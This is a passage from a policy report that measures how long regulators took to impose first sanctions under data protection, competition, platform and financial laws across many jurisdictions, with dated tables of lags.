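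noyb offers a blunter explanation, which is that Ireland did not want to enforce the law. In noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023), the group says its chairman, Max Schrems, needed three rounds of litigation against the Irish regulator to obtain the largest GDPR fine so far, €1.2 billion on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The group puts the wait at more than ten years. Part of that wait came before the GDPR existed, so it cannot all count towards this law's lag. Still, 85 months passed between enactment and that decision. It was the first fine on one of the very largest platforms to reach about 1% of worldwide revenue, and a reader who finds the test based on local turnover too generous could use 85 months instead of 33.

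Courts can also overturn large fines. Luxembourg, the lead authority for Amazon, fined the company €746 million in July 2021. A court dismissed Amazon's appeal in March 2025, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026). CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) records that a further ruling a year later set the fine aside and sent the case back to the regulator. Almost ten years after the GDPR was enacted, the amount Amazon would have to pay was still undecided. The reversal probably also explains most of the gap between two totals for GDPR fines published in 2026, €7.1 billion from DLA Piper and €6.11 billion from CMS.

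### What the new procedural regulation changes

The EU has since tried to speed up cross-border cases. It adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure on 26 November 2025, and Arthur Cox's *Cross-Border Processing Complaints* (2025) gives 2 April 2027 as its application date. The regulation, *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Parliament and Council, 2025), makes three changes relevant to delay.

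It makes authorities raise disagreements earlier. Within three months of confirming that it is in charge, the lead authority must send the others a summary of the key issues, including the breaches it plans to investigate and the remedies it is considering. The others normally have four weeks to comment. If they still cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the EDPB for an urgent ruling before going further. Under this rule, the authorities in the Twitter case would have argued about which breaches to examine near the start of the investigation.

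It also gives the lead authority 15 months to issue a draft decision, which the authority can extend once by up to 12 months if the case is complex. Straightforward cases can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. Authorities must close a complaint early if the company has already fixed the problem and the complainant doesn't object.

The deadline might not have changed either Irish case, because Ireland produced the Twitter draft in 16 months and the WhatsApp draft in 24, both within the 27 months allowed with an extension. Objections, revision, the EDPB's ruling and the final decision can add seven or eight months, so a case could take almost three years without anyone missing a deadline. Massé had proposed requiring a draft within eight months of the complaint.

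A decision remains valid even if the authority misses a deadline. This keeps good cases from failing on a technicality, but it also removes the most obvious penalty for lateness. The two remaining penalties are weaker. A court can consider the missed deadline when a complainant sues the authority for inaction. If the extended limit passes without a draft, another authority that has warned of an urgent need to act may impose provisional measures in its own country.

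noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) predicts that the regulation may bring more confusion and complexity than speed. The evidence will take years to arrive, because the new rules for investigations cover only complaints filed, and inquiries opened, after the application date. noyb's 460 pending cases will mostly continue under the old ones. The EDPB will at least have to publish the average duration of concluded cross-border cases, a figure that outsiders have had to piece together from individual decisions.

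### The share of cases that end in a fine

On average, 1.3% of GDPR cases before national authorities from 2018 to 2023 led to a fine, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025). Critics of GDPR enforcement cite this statistic most often. noyb calculated it from EDPB figures, counting both complaints and investigations that authorities had opened themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84%, and the Netherlands the lowest, 0.03%. Ireland's was 0.26%.

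The figure roughly measures how rarely a complaint leads to a fine. It is less reliable as a measure of how many breaches go unpunished, because the denominator includes complaints that were mistaken or that the company settled by, say, sending someone a copy of their data. Cases that ended in an order or reprimand also count as unpunished, as do cases from 2023 that may have ended in a fine later, which is the same right-censoring problem that affects unenforced laws. National authorities probably also differ in what they record as a case, which could explain some of the more than 200-fold gap between Slovakia and the Netherlands. noyb does not say whether its average pools all cases or gives each country equal weight.

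noyb also compares Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022, from 15,128 complaints, with the country's 3.7 million speeding tickets. The comparison is weak, since a camera can prove speeding in an instant and nobody has counted how many complaints about speeding end in a ticket.

The country figures are a poor measure of lag because an authority can act quickly on an important case and still dismiss thousands of minor ones. France fined in only 0.10% of cases, almost the lowest rate in the EU, yet it imposed the first meaningful sanction.

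noyb's figures on its own cases say more about waiting times. In May 2023 the group had filed more than 800, and authorities had not decided 85.9% of them. More than 58% had been waiting for over 18 months, and only 3.9% had ended in a legal finding. But noyb chooses disputed points of law and powerful opponents, so its cases should take longer than most. It also files in batches, including 101 complaints about data transfers to the United States, and one stalled question can hold up a whole batch.

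Public records of GDPR fines are incomplete. CMS's tracker had recorded 2,685 fines with full details by March 2026, but CMS believes the true number of cases is much higher, because some countries treat publication as a punishment in itself and often don't publish fines. The earliest publicly recorded fine may therefore not have been the first one issued.

### California

California's governor signed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) on 28 June 2018. Its duties applied from 1 January 2020, but the attorney general could not enforce them until 1 July 2020, and the detailed regulations only took effect that August. Individuals may sue only over certain data breaches, so the state had to enforce nearly everything else.

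The first public penalty came on 24 August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The attorney general said that Sephora had let other companies track its customers in exchange for advertising and analytics services, had not told customers that this was a sale of their data, and had ignored opt-out signals sent by their browsers. The penalty came 50 months after the law was enacted and 26 months after the attorney general gained the power to enforce it.

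Part of that delay came from the law's right to cure. Until 2023, the attorney general had to give a firm 30 days to fix a violation before suing it. In July 2021, the attorney general's office reported that 75% of the firms it had notified did so in time. Sephora did not fix its violations within the 30 days. A right to cure can postpone the first sanction even while the regulator is actively enforcing the law, in which case the lag overstates how long the law went unenforced.

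Whether the Sephora settlement was meaningful depends on the target test, which is hard to apply to privacy laws because they cover so many kinds of company. Here, a large company that collects or trades customer data counts as a target, so Sephora qualifies. Although $1.2 million was small for the company, the court's judgment also required it to honour opt-outs, change its contracts and report to the state. If the CCPA was aimed chiefly at the largest platforms, meaningful enforcement would have to come later. The penalties that followed, up to the end of 2025, were against companies such as DoorDash, Honda and the health website Healthline.

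In November 2020, before the attorney general had penalized anyone, California's voters approved a second law, Proposition 24, which strengthened the CCPA and created a specialized regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The state appointed the agency's board in March 2021, and its first director started that October. The new duties applied from January 2023, and the agency could enforce them from July 2023. But it did not finish its first set of regulations until March 2023, and a business group persuaded a court to delay their enforcement by a year. An appeals court reversed that ruling in February 2024. The agency issued its first fine under the CCPA, $632,500 against Honda, in March 2025, 52 months after the vote. The new agency's lag differed by only two months from that of the long-established attorney general's office.

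### Brazil and South Africa

In both Brazil and South Africa, the head of the regulator was in office years before the regulator had the procedures it needed to punish anyone.

Brazil's president signed the General Data Protection Law (LGPD) on 14 August 2018 but vetoed the part that created a regulator, arguing that Congress could not set up an executive agency by itself. He created one by decree that December. Its directors took office only in November 2020, two months after the law's duties began to apply. Congress had already postponed the law's penalties until August 2021, citing the pandemic.

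Even then the authority could not fine anyone, because the law required it first to publish a method for calculating fines, which it did in February 2023. Under the definition used here, the regulator was not staffed until that month, 54 months after enactment. The first fine followed within five months, in July 2023, for a lag of 59 months. The authority fined Telekall, a tiny telemarketing firm that had offered lists of voters' WhatsApp numbers to political campaigns, 14,400 reais, or about $3,000.

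Brazil's legislators plainly did not have companies like Telekall in mind. In July 2024, the authority ordered a much larger company, Meta, to stop training AI models on Brazilians' posts. But the order was provisional, and the authority lifted it eight weeks later after Meta agreed to changes. By the end of 2025, the authority had issued no final decision against a company like Meta.

South Africa has the longest lag of any jurisdiction in this section. Its president signed the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) in November 2013. The Information Regulator's first members took office in December 2016, but the government did not bring most of the Act into force until July 2020. Organizations then had a year to comply, so the Act applied to them from 1 July 2021, 91 months after enactment.

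In 2022 the regulator set up the committee that reviews its cases. In May 2023 it issued one of its first enforcement notices, to the Department of Justice, which had let its antivirus licences lapse before a ransomware attack. The department missed the deadline for renewing them, and in July the regulator fined it 5 million rand, about $270,000. The notice came about 114 months after the law was passed and 22 months after the application date, so the government's delay in starting the law accounts for four fifths of the lag.

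Neither decision was meaningful in the sense used here, because a government department is not a firm. A better candidate is the notice the regulator announced in September 2023 against Dis-Chem, a large pharmacy chain, after a breach exposed the records of about 3.6 million people. The regulator told the company to improve its security and its contracts with suppliers.

### Singapore, Thailand and India

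Singapore kept to a schedule. Its Personal Data Protection Act became law in November 2012, and the government set up the regulator in January 2013, 18 months before the main duties applied in July 2014. The regulator announced its first decisions under those duties in April 2016, against eleven organizations at once. The largest fine, 50,000 Singapore dollars, went to K Box, a karaoke chain that had exposed the details of 317,000 members. The lag was 41 months. (The Act also contains separate rules on unwanted marketing calls, under which prosecutors won convictions earlier.)

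Singapore had a regulator ready in advance but still took 22 months from the application date to impose its first sanction, the same as South Africa. Its first meaningful sanction is hard to date because the early fines were small, as were many of the organizations fined. One decision that clearly counts as meaningful came in September 2020, when the regulator fined the ride-hailing company Grab only 10,000 Singapore dollars for exposing users' data but ordered it to change how it designed its apps within 120 days.

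Thailand published its Personal Data Protection Act in May 2019 and planned to apply it a year later. The government postponed it twice during the pandemic, until 1 June 2022, and appointed the regulator's committee only in January 2022. The first fine came in August 2024, 63 months after the law was published, and the postponements account for 24 of those months. The regulator fined a computer retailer, which Thai media named as JIB, 7 million baht (about $200,000) and ordered it to improve its security after scammers obtained its customers' data. The retailer had more than 100,000 customers but no data protection officer, and it had reported the leak late.

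India had not begun enforcing its Digital Personal Data Protection Act by early December 2026, almost 40 months after the president approved it on 11 August 2023. The Act let the government choose when each part would take effect. Rules the government published in November 2025 created a Data Protection Board at once but delayed the main duties for 18 months, until May 2027. Unless the government brings that date forward, the lag for the main duties will be at least 45 months.

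### Illinois and enforcement by private lawsuit

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in October 2008 after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt, leaving customers to wonder who would get their prints. The Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. No regulator enforces it, and it took effect without a grace period. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless.

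The first significant lawsuits, against Facebook and the photo company Shutterfly, came only in 2015, even though the law required no new agency or rules. Few companies used such technology on consumers in the early years, and lawyers seem to have overlooked the Act. A court approved the first class settlement, $1.5 million from the tanning salon chain L.A. Tan, a year and a half later, in December 2016. If a court-approved settlement counts as a sanction, as it did for Sephora, the lag was 98 months.

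The first meaningful sanction under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act took 149 months. In February 2021, a federal judge approved a settlement in which Facebook paid $650 million for scanning faces in users' photos and agreed to turn face recognition off by default for those affected. The Illinois Supreme Court had helped in 2019 by ruling that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. That made every illegal scan a potential claim, and many more suits followed.

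A private suit also restricted Clearview AI's business, which European regulators had been unable to do. The company had left its European fines unpaid, but in May 2022 it settled an Illinois case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed to stop offering its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

### Dates and lags

The table gives months from enactment, with months from the application date in brackets. "Staffed" means the regulator had met all four conditions set out earlier, and some of these dates are approximate. The GDPR row uses the British order of July 2018 as the first sanction. Counting only fines would give 29 months.

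| Law | Enacted | Duties applied | Regulator staffed | First sanction | First meaningful sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Apr 2016 | May 2018 | Varied; many authorities not ready in May 2018 | Jul 2018: 26 (1) | Jan 2019: 33 (8) |
| California: CCPA | Jun 2018 | Jan 2020 | By Aug 2020 | Aug 2022: 50 (32) | Same decision |
| California: Proposition 24 agency | Nov 2020 | Jan 2023 | By Mar 2023 | Mar 2025: 52 (26) | Same decision |
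| Brazil: LGPD | Aug 2018 | Sep 2020 | Feb 2023 | Jul 2023: 59 (34) | None by end of 2025: over 88 (over 63) |
| South Africa: POPIA | Nov 2013 | Jul 2021 | 2022 | May 2023: about 114 (22) | Sep 2023: about 118 (26) |
| Singapore: 2012 Act | Nov 2012 | Jul 2014 | Probably by Jul 2014 | Apr 2016: 41 (22) | Sep 2020 at the latest: 94 (74) |
| Thailand: 2019 Act | May 2019 | Jun 2022 | During 2022 | Aug 2024: 63 (27) | Same decision |
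| India: 2023 Act | Aug 2023 | Due May 2027 | Board created Nov 2025 | None: over 39 | None: over 39 |
| Illinois: biometric privacy | Oct 2008 | Oct 2008 | No regulator | Dec 2016: 98 (98) | Feb 2021: 149 (149) |

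## Competition and platform laws

The European Commission imposed the first fines under the EU's two main platform laws 31 and 38 months after enactment, both times on companies that legislators plainly had in mind. Regulators took much longer to enforce general competition laws against such companies, 89 months in China and 181 in India. Those laws cover every industry, and new agencies tend to start with easier targets, such as film producers or concrete suppliers. The Commission's record is the most relevant to AI because the Commission also enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

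### What the competition datasets can measure

More than 130 jurisdictions have competition laws, and *Competition Law Gone Global* (Bradford, Chilton and colleagues, 2018) introduced two datasets that come close to providing the large sample that technology laws lack. The first covers 700 laws from 131 jurisdictions, up to 2010, and includes the year each law passed. The second covers enforcement in 100 jurisdictions. It records each agency's first year, budget and staff, and the number of investigations the agency closed each year with a fine or other remedy. It counts cartel cases, in which competitors collude, separately from abuse of dominance cases, in which a powerful firm shuts out rivals or exploits customers.

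One could estimate the delay by subtracting the year a law passed from the first year in which an agency closed a case with a remedy. The paper doesn't do this, and its data would support only a rough estimate. The team asked agencies for figures from 1990, 1995 and every year from 2000 to 2010, so the data would usually miss a first fine in 1992. Only 15 jurisdictions supplied anything for 1990 and 38 for 1995, compared with 97 for 2010. Some agencies reported a budget but no case numbers, which doesn't necessarily mean they had no cases. The data are most usable for laws passed from about 2000 onwards, but the series ends too soon for the newest of these.

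The counts also don't identify the firms. In 2010, Russia closed 1,453 dominance investigations with a remedy, 89% of the world total, while the United States closed two and the European Commission four. The Russian agency told the researchers that it handles many small cases. The data could therefore help date the first sanctions under a law, but not the first meaningful ones.

The datasets show that countries can pass a competition law well before they enforce it. By 2010, 135 jurisdictions had a competition law but only 116 had a dedicated agency, and the laws passed in the Dominican Republic and Botswana were not yet in effect. A large budget did not guarantee quick results. China's three agencies had a combined $220 million in 2010, second only to the American agencies, while the median agency had $3.3 million. Yet the Chinese agencies closed no dominance case with a remedy that year.

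Most research on how laws spread covers only their adoption. *Dynamic Diffusion* (Bradford, Chilton and Linos, 2022) points out that the usual survival models treat a country as "dying" when it adopts its first law on a subject. A study of enforcement would have to measure time from adoption, which is where those models stop.

### India, Hong Kong and China

India's president approved the Competition Act, 2002 on 13 January 2003, and the government set up a commission that October. A lawyer then went to the Supreme Court, arguing that the commission would act as a court and so needed a judge to lead it. Parliament responded in 2007 by creating a separate tribunal for appeals. The bans on cartels and abuse of dominance applied from 20 May 2009, 76 months after enactment.

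After that the commission moved fairly quickly. Its first case concerned film producers who had boycotted multiplex cinemas, and in May 2011 it fined 27 of them 100,000 rupees (about $2,200) each. A month later it fined the National Stock Exchange 5% of its average turnover for pricing that squeezed a rival. The second fine meets the test for a meaningful sanction, because competition laws are meant to restrain dominant firms like the exchange.

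In February 2018, the commission fined Google 1.36 billion rupees (about $21 million) for favouring its own services in search results, following complaints from 2012. Google appealed, and the clearest change in its conduct came after a later case about Android. In January 2023, when the Act was 20 years old, the Supreme Court declined to suspend the commission's orders, and Google then agreed to let Indian phone makers license its apps separately.

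Hong Kong's legislature passed its Competition Ordinance in June 2012, and the main rules took effect on 14 December 2015. The Competition Commission cannot impose fines itself and must prove its case before a tribunal, and this two-step system was slow. The Commission filed its first cases in 2017, and the tribunal found the defendants liable in May 2019. In April 2020 the tribunal imposed the first financial penalties, on contractors who had divided up the renovation work on a housing estate. This was 94 months after the law passed and 52 months after the main rules took effect.

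No large platform company had received a penalty in Hong Kong by the end of 2025. The closest case involved Nutanix, an American software company, and concerned rigged bids for a charity's computer system. The Commission dealt with platforms through negotiated commitments instead. In May 2020 Booking.com, Expedia and Trip.com promised to drop clauses that stopped hotels from offering better terms elsewhere, and the food delivery companies Foodpanda and Deliveroo made commitments in 2023. A company that breaks a commitment can face tribunal proceedings, but the commitment involves no finding that the company broke the law, so it doesn't count as a sanction here.

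China adopted its Anti-Monopoly Law on 30 August 2007, and the law took effect on 1 August 2008. The earliest decisions concerned mergers. In November 2008 the commerce ministry attached conditions to InBev's purchase of the American brewer Anheuser-Busch, and in March 2009 it blocked Coca-Cola from buying a Chinese juice maker. These decisions were binding, but they did not penalize the companies for breaking the law. One of the earliest cartel fines was against concrete suppliers in the city of Lianyungang in August 2010, about 36 months after enactment.

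The chip designer Qualcomm was the first large technology company to be fined. In February 2015 Chinese authorities fined it 6.1 billion yuan (about $975 million), 8% of its Chinese turnover, and made it change how it licensed its patents. China's own internet companies did not face a serious penalty until later. Regulators opened a case against Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan the following April for forcing merchants to sell only on its sites. This was more than 12 years after the law began to apply, probably because the government tolerated the platforms' conduct while they grew and then stopped tolerating it. Procedure cannot explain the delay, since the case itself took less than four months.

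### The Digital Markets Act, stage by stage

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. Gatekeepers must, for example, let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and may not rank their own services above those of rivals. The EU enacted the DMA on 14 September 2022. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), it entered into force that November and became applicable on 2 May 2023. However, its main duties cover only companies that the Commission has designated, and the Commission did not designate the first six until 5 September 2023. Those companies had six months to comply, so the duties took effect for them on 7 March 2024, 18 months after enactment.

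Designation settles early whether the law covers a company, but the company can challenge it in court. Apple did, and the EU's General Court dismissed its case on 8 July 2026, 34 months after the designation, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Apple could still appeal on points of law. A court challenge does not by itself suspend a company's duties, so Apple had to comply while its case was pending. A month before the Apple ruling, Meta won part of a DMA case, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

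The European Commission's decision on Google Search, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), gives the date of each later stage. On 7 March 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, submitted the compliance report required of every gatekeeper. The Commission assessed whether the measures in it were enough and opened formal proceedings on 25 March.

The Commission then sent Alphabet four information requests between May and August 2024, and received the last answer on 9 September. On 19 March 2025 it issued preliminary findings, the DMA's equivalent of a statement of objections. Alphabet had told the Commission two weeks earlier that its measures complied and that it had not changed them since the previous year.

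Alphabet could then see the file and reply, and the Commission had to consult a committee of national representatives before deciding. It adopted the Google Search decision on 23 July 2026, 28 months after opening the case. Sixteen of those months came after the preliminary findings, so the company's defence and the final decision took longer than gathering the evidence.

A final decision usually combines a fine with an order to stop. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the fine in the Google search case at €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover. A second decision that day, on the Google Play app store, brought the total to €890 million, according to The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026). Rao (2026), in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*, reported that Google had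 60 days to comply or face further periodic penalties. Because these penalties can build up daily, they are a stronger threat than the fine to a company that doesn't intend to comply.

The Commission opened its cases against Apple and Meta on the same day as the Google cases but finished them in 13 months. It sent preliminary findings in June and July 2024 and announced the first DMA fines on 23 April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for not offering users a version of its services that used less of their data (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*).

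The DMA asks the Commission to try to decide within 12 months. The Commission had expected to announce the Apple and Meta decisions in March 2025 but delayed them by a few weeks during a trade dispute with the United States, according to Michigan Public's *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025). The 15 extra months for Google Search probably have more to do with the subject of the case than with politics. Apple's restrictions were in its contracts, whereas for Google the Commission had to compare how a search page treats shopping, flights, hotels, maps, translation and several other services.

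It's doubtful whether the first DMA fines were large enough to be meaningful. Apple's €500 million fine reaches 1% of its EU turnover only if that turnover is €50 billion or less, and Meta's €200 million fine does so only if its EU turnover is €20 billion or less. The digital rights network EDRi called the fines low in *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025) and wondered whether they would change anything. But both decisions also ordered the companies to change their conduct within 60 days, so they pass the test on conduct.

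Apple rewrote its European App Store terms in June 2025, as the 60 days ran out, but also introduced new fees. Meta had already launched a version with less personalized advertising in November 2024, while the case was open, and in December 2025 it promised to give users a clearer choice. Both companies were still appealing in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report*.

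The Commission also regards fines as a small part of enforcement, and in its review it describes continuous dialogue with companies as the main method. By April 2026 it had opened seven non-compliance cases, of which two had ended in fines and one had closed after Apple changed its practices. The Google decisions in July ended two of the other four. The Commission credits the Act with new app stores, more use of alternative browsers, and messaging services that can connect to WhatsApp. It was assessing its own work, and it conceded that some gatekeepers had chosen approaches "that may delay or limit effective implementation". Still, companies made many of these changes around March 2024, a year before anyone paid a fine.

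### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU enacted on 19 October 2022, covers illegal content, advertising and other risks on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, a tenth of the population. The Commission designated the first 19 on 25 April 2023, and Reed Smith's *D(SA)-Day for VLOPs and VLOSEs* notes that each had four months to comply. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that only the Commission enforces the duties on systemic risk, so no national authority can delay a case as Ireland's could under the GDPR.

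The platforms pay for this supervision. The Commission had charged them €58.2 million, and several sued over the fees (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*). In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act, but it kept the decisions in effect while the Commission corrected the mistake.

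The European Commission issued the first DSA fine, of €120 million, to X on 5 December 2025. According to its list of DSA enforcement actions, it had requested information from X on 12 October 2023, opened formal proceedings on 18 December and issued preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. The 38 months from the law's passage to the fine included a grace period of about 10 months, four months until the case opened and almost 24 months to decide it.

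The Commission already had decades of experience in competition cases when it began enforcing both laws, and it adopted procedural rules for each in the first half of 2023, before the main duties applied. It also had staff in place from the start, or very nearly. This helps explain why it opened a case so soon, but it still took two years to decide the X case.

It took that long even though the breaches were among the simpler ones. X sold a blue checkmark that looked like proof of identity, kept a poor public record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted data. The Commission had not yet resolved harder questions about illegal content and manipulation, and in January 2026 it added an investigation of X's chatbot Grok. The fine easily passes the size test because X's turnover is far below €12 billion. X challenged the fine in court and also produced a plan to correct the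 breaches, which the Commission accepted on 15 July 2026, almost 45 months after enactment.

The months between stages vary a good deal in the Commission's finished cases:

| Case | Opening to preliminary findings | Preliminary findings to fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, App Store (DMA) | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Meta, personalized advertising (DMA) | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Google Search (DMA) | 12 | 16 | 28 |
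| X (DSA) | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Temu (DSA) | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| AliExpress (DSA) | 15 | 13 | 28 |

The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026 and accepted its action plan in October. In July it fined AliExpress, another online marketplace, €550 million for failing to curb unsafe and counterfeit goods. ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026) called the fine a record.

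Because the table includes only finished cases, it makes the Commission look faster than it is. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta that cover scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings on the advertisements on 3 December 2026, 31 months later. Next, Meta replies while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, compared with 10% for a first breach of the DMA. In the six finished cases, the final stage took at least ten months.

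The Commission can move much faster when it threatens interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent serious harm while a case continues. On 22 April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that paid users rewards for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them voluntarily within two days. By 5 August it had made a binding commitment to withdraw the feature from the EU permanently (Cullen International, 2024). The case took three and a half months. If commitments counted as sanctions, the DSA's lag would be 22 months instead of 38. The threat worked partly because TikTok only had to give up one new feature, and a company might fight harder over its main product.

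Private claimants can also act faster than the Commission. In October 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom persuaded an Amsterdam court to order Meta to let users keep a feed that does not rely on profiling, as the DSA requires. The order came two months before the Commission fined X, but it was provisional, so it doesn't count as the first enforcement.

The DSA's strictest duties apply later to platforms that grow large later. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024 and fined it 24 months later. It designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026. The strictest duties will therefore apply to ChatGPT only from about the end of the year, although the DSA is already four years old.

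### Germany, the UK and Japan

Germany acted before the EU. Section 19a of its competition act took effect on 19 January 2021, a day after enactment, and allows the Federal Cartel Office to ban certain practices by companies with exceptional power across markets. The law imposes no duty on a company until the office has designated it and then forbidden the specific conduct. The office designated Google in December 2021 and later Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, which removes a round of litigation, but Amazon's challenge to its designation still took 21 months. Amazon lost in April 2024, and Apple lost a similar case in March 2025.

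In October 2023, 33 months after enactment, Google gave the office binding commitments to give users more choice over whether its services could combine their data. The first outright ban seems to have come in February 2026, when the office prohibited Amazon from controlling the prices that independent sellers charge on its German marketplace and moved to recover about €59 million in gains. That decision came 61 months after enactment, twice the DMA's lag, although the German law had no grace period and the regulator was experienced. Amazon said it would appeal.

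The UK's digital markets regime also requires several steps before any penalty. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act became law on 24 May 2024, and the regime started on 1 January 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority has up to nine months, which can be extended, to decide whether to designate a company. It must then write conduct requirements for that company, and can fine it only for breaching them. The authority designated Google's search business on 10 October 2025 and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms 12 days later. It proposed the first requirements for Google Search in January 2026. For app stores, it preferred voluntary commitments from Apple and Google, which it cannot enforce with fines. At the end of 2025, 19 months after enactment, there were still no conduct requirements for any company to breach.

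Japan set out companies' duties in the statute itself. The Diet passed a law on competition in smartphone software in June 2024, the Japan Fair Trade Commission designated Apple and Google in March 2025, and the duties took effect on 18 December 2025. Apple opened iPhones in Japan to other app stores and payment methods just before that deadline. The commission can impose a surcharge of 20% of the relevant turnover, which may have encouraged Apple to comply. The commission had penalized nobody by the end of 2025, two weeks after the duties took effect.

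The UK's Online Safety Act had the shortest lag of any law in this section, but the first fine was against a minor platform. The Act became law on 26 October 2023 and made Ofcom, the existing communications regulator, responsible for enforcing it. Ofcom published its first codes of practice on illegal content in December 2024, and the corresponding duties applied from 17 March 2025. In October 2025, 24 months after enactment, Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring an information request.

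4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that the regulator had no authority over it. As with the unpaid European fines on Clearview AI, there was no obvious way for the penalty to change the company's conduct. In December 2025 Ofcom fined a pornography company, AVS Group, £1 million for inadequate age checks. By the end of that year, Ofcom had not fined any of the biggest social networks under the Act. Many large sites had nonetheless introduced age checks by July 2025, when the duties to protect children took effect.

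### Dates and lags

The table gives months from enactment, with months from the application date in brackets. The last column covers sanctions on large platform, device and chip companies, and every sanction in it also meets the test for a meaningful one. Under the general competition laws of India, China and Hong Kong, other kinds of companies may have received meaningful sanctions earlier. India's stock exchange, for example, was fined after 101 months. South Korea's in-app payment law, with a lag of about 62 months, belongs with the platform laws. Lags marked "over" are minimums, counted to the end of 2025.

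| Law | Enacted | Duties applied | First sanction | First sanction on a major technology company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: Competition Act | Jan 2003 | May 2009 | May 2011: 100 (24) | Feb 2018: 181 (105) |
| China: Anti-Monopoly Law | Aug 2007 | Aug 2008 | Aug 2010: about 36 (about 25) | Feb 2015: 89 (78) |
| Hong Kong: Competition Ordinance | Jun 2012 | Dec 2015 | Apr 2020: 94 (52) | None: over 162 (over 120) |
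| Germany: section 19a | Jan 2021 | Jan 2021, after designation and a ban | Feb 2026: 61 (61) | Same decision |
| EU: Digital Markets Act | Sep 2022 | Mar 2024 | Apr 2025: 31 (14) | Same decisions |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Oct 2022 | Aug 2023 | Dec 2025: 38 (27) | Same decision |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Oct 2023 | Mar 2025 | Oct 2025: 24 (7) | None: over 26 (over 9) |
| UK: digital markets regime | May 2024 | Not by end of 2025 | None: over 19 | None: over 19 |
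| Japan: smartphone software law | Jun 2024 | Dec 2025 | None: over 18 (under 1) | None: over 18 (under 1) |

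## Financial technology laws

Financial regulators can often refuse a firm permission to trade before they have punished anyone. In the four licensing regimes covered here that are already in force, the first binding decision came between 20 and 46 months after enactment. The time to the first sanction varied much more, from 20 months in Japan and the EU to 62 in the UK and 85 in New York. Licensing was weakest against firms already in business, because legislators let them keep trading while they waited for a licensing decision.

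### Permission before punishment

Under the laws covered so far, a firm can usually carry on until the regulator has proved a breach. A licensing law instead makes it illegal to run the business without approval. The applicant must show that it is fit to trade, and the regulator can refuse without proving that the applicant has broken any rule. A slow regulator therefore hurts new applicants, which cannot open until they get an answer. After granting a licence, the regulator can still attach conditions to it, suspend it or withdraw it.

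Licensing regimes need an extra date for this reason, the date of the first binding act. This is the first decision that stops a firm from trading or restricts how it trades, whether or not the firm has broken the law. Refusing a license is a binding act but not a sanction, because it imposes no penalty for a breach. Suspending a firm for breaking the rules is both a binding act and a sanction.

Neither date reflects the firms that leave because they expect a refusal or don't want the expense of applying. *New York approves first virtual currency licence* (Hamblin, 2015) describes a flurry of virtual currency businesses moving from New York to the Isle of Man while the state was still working on its rules.

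### A new bureau with bank examiners

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) doesn't license banks, so it offers a comparison with the licensing regimes. It also shows how quickly a new agency can act. The Dodd-Frank Act created the bureau after the financial crisis. The president signed the act on 21 July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later, when it took over consumer protection powers and some staff from older agencies.

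The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced its first public enforcement action on 18 July 2012 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2012). It ordered Capital One to refund about $140 million to two million customers and pay a $25 million penalty. When customers phoned to activate new credit cards, call-centre staff working for the bank's contractors had pressured or misled them into buying extras such as payment protection. Capital One also agreed to pay $35 million to the Comptroller of the Currency, an older bank regulator (Mallesons, *First Public Enforcement Action by US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2012).

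The lag was 24 months from enactment and 12 from the bureau's opening, shorter than for any of the new data protection or competition agencies described earlier. The bureau had no director until January 2012 and could not use most of its new powers without one. It issued its first order about six months after the director was appointed.

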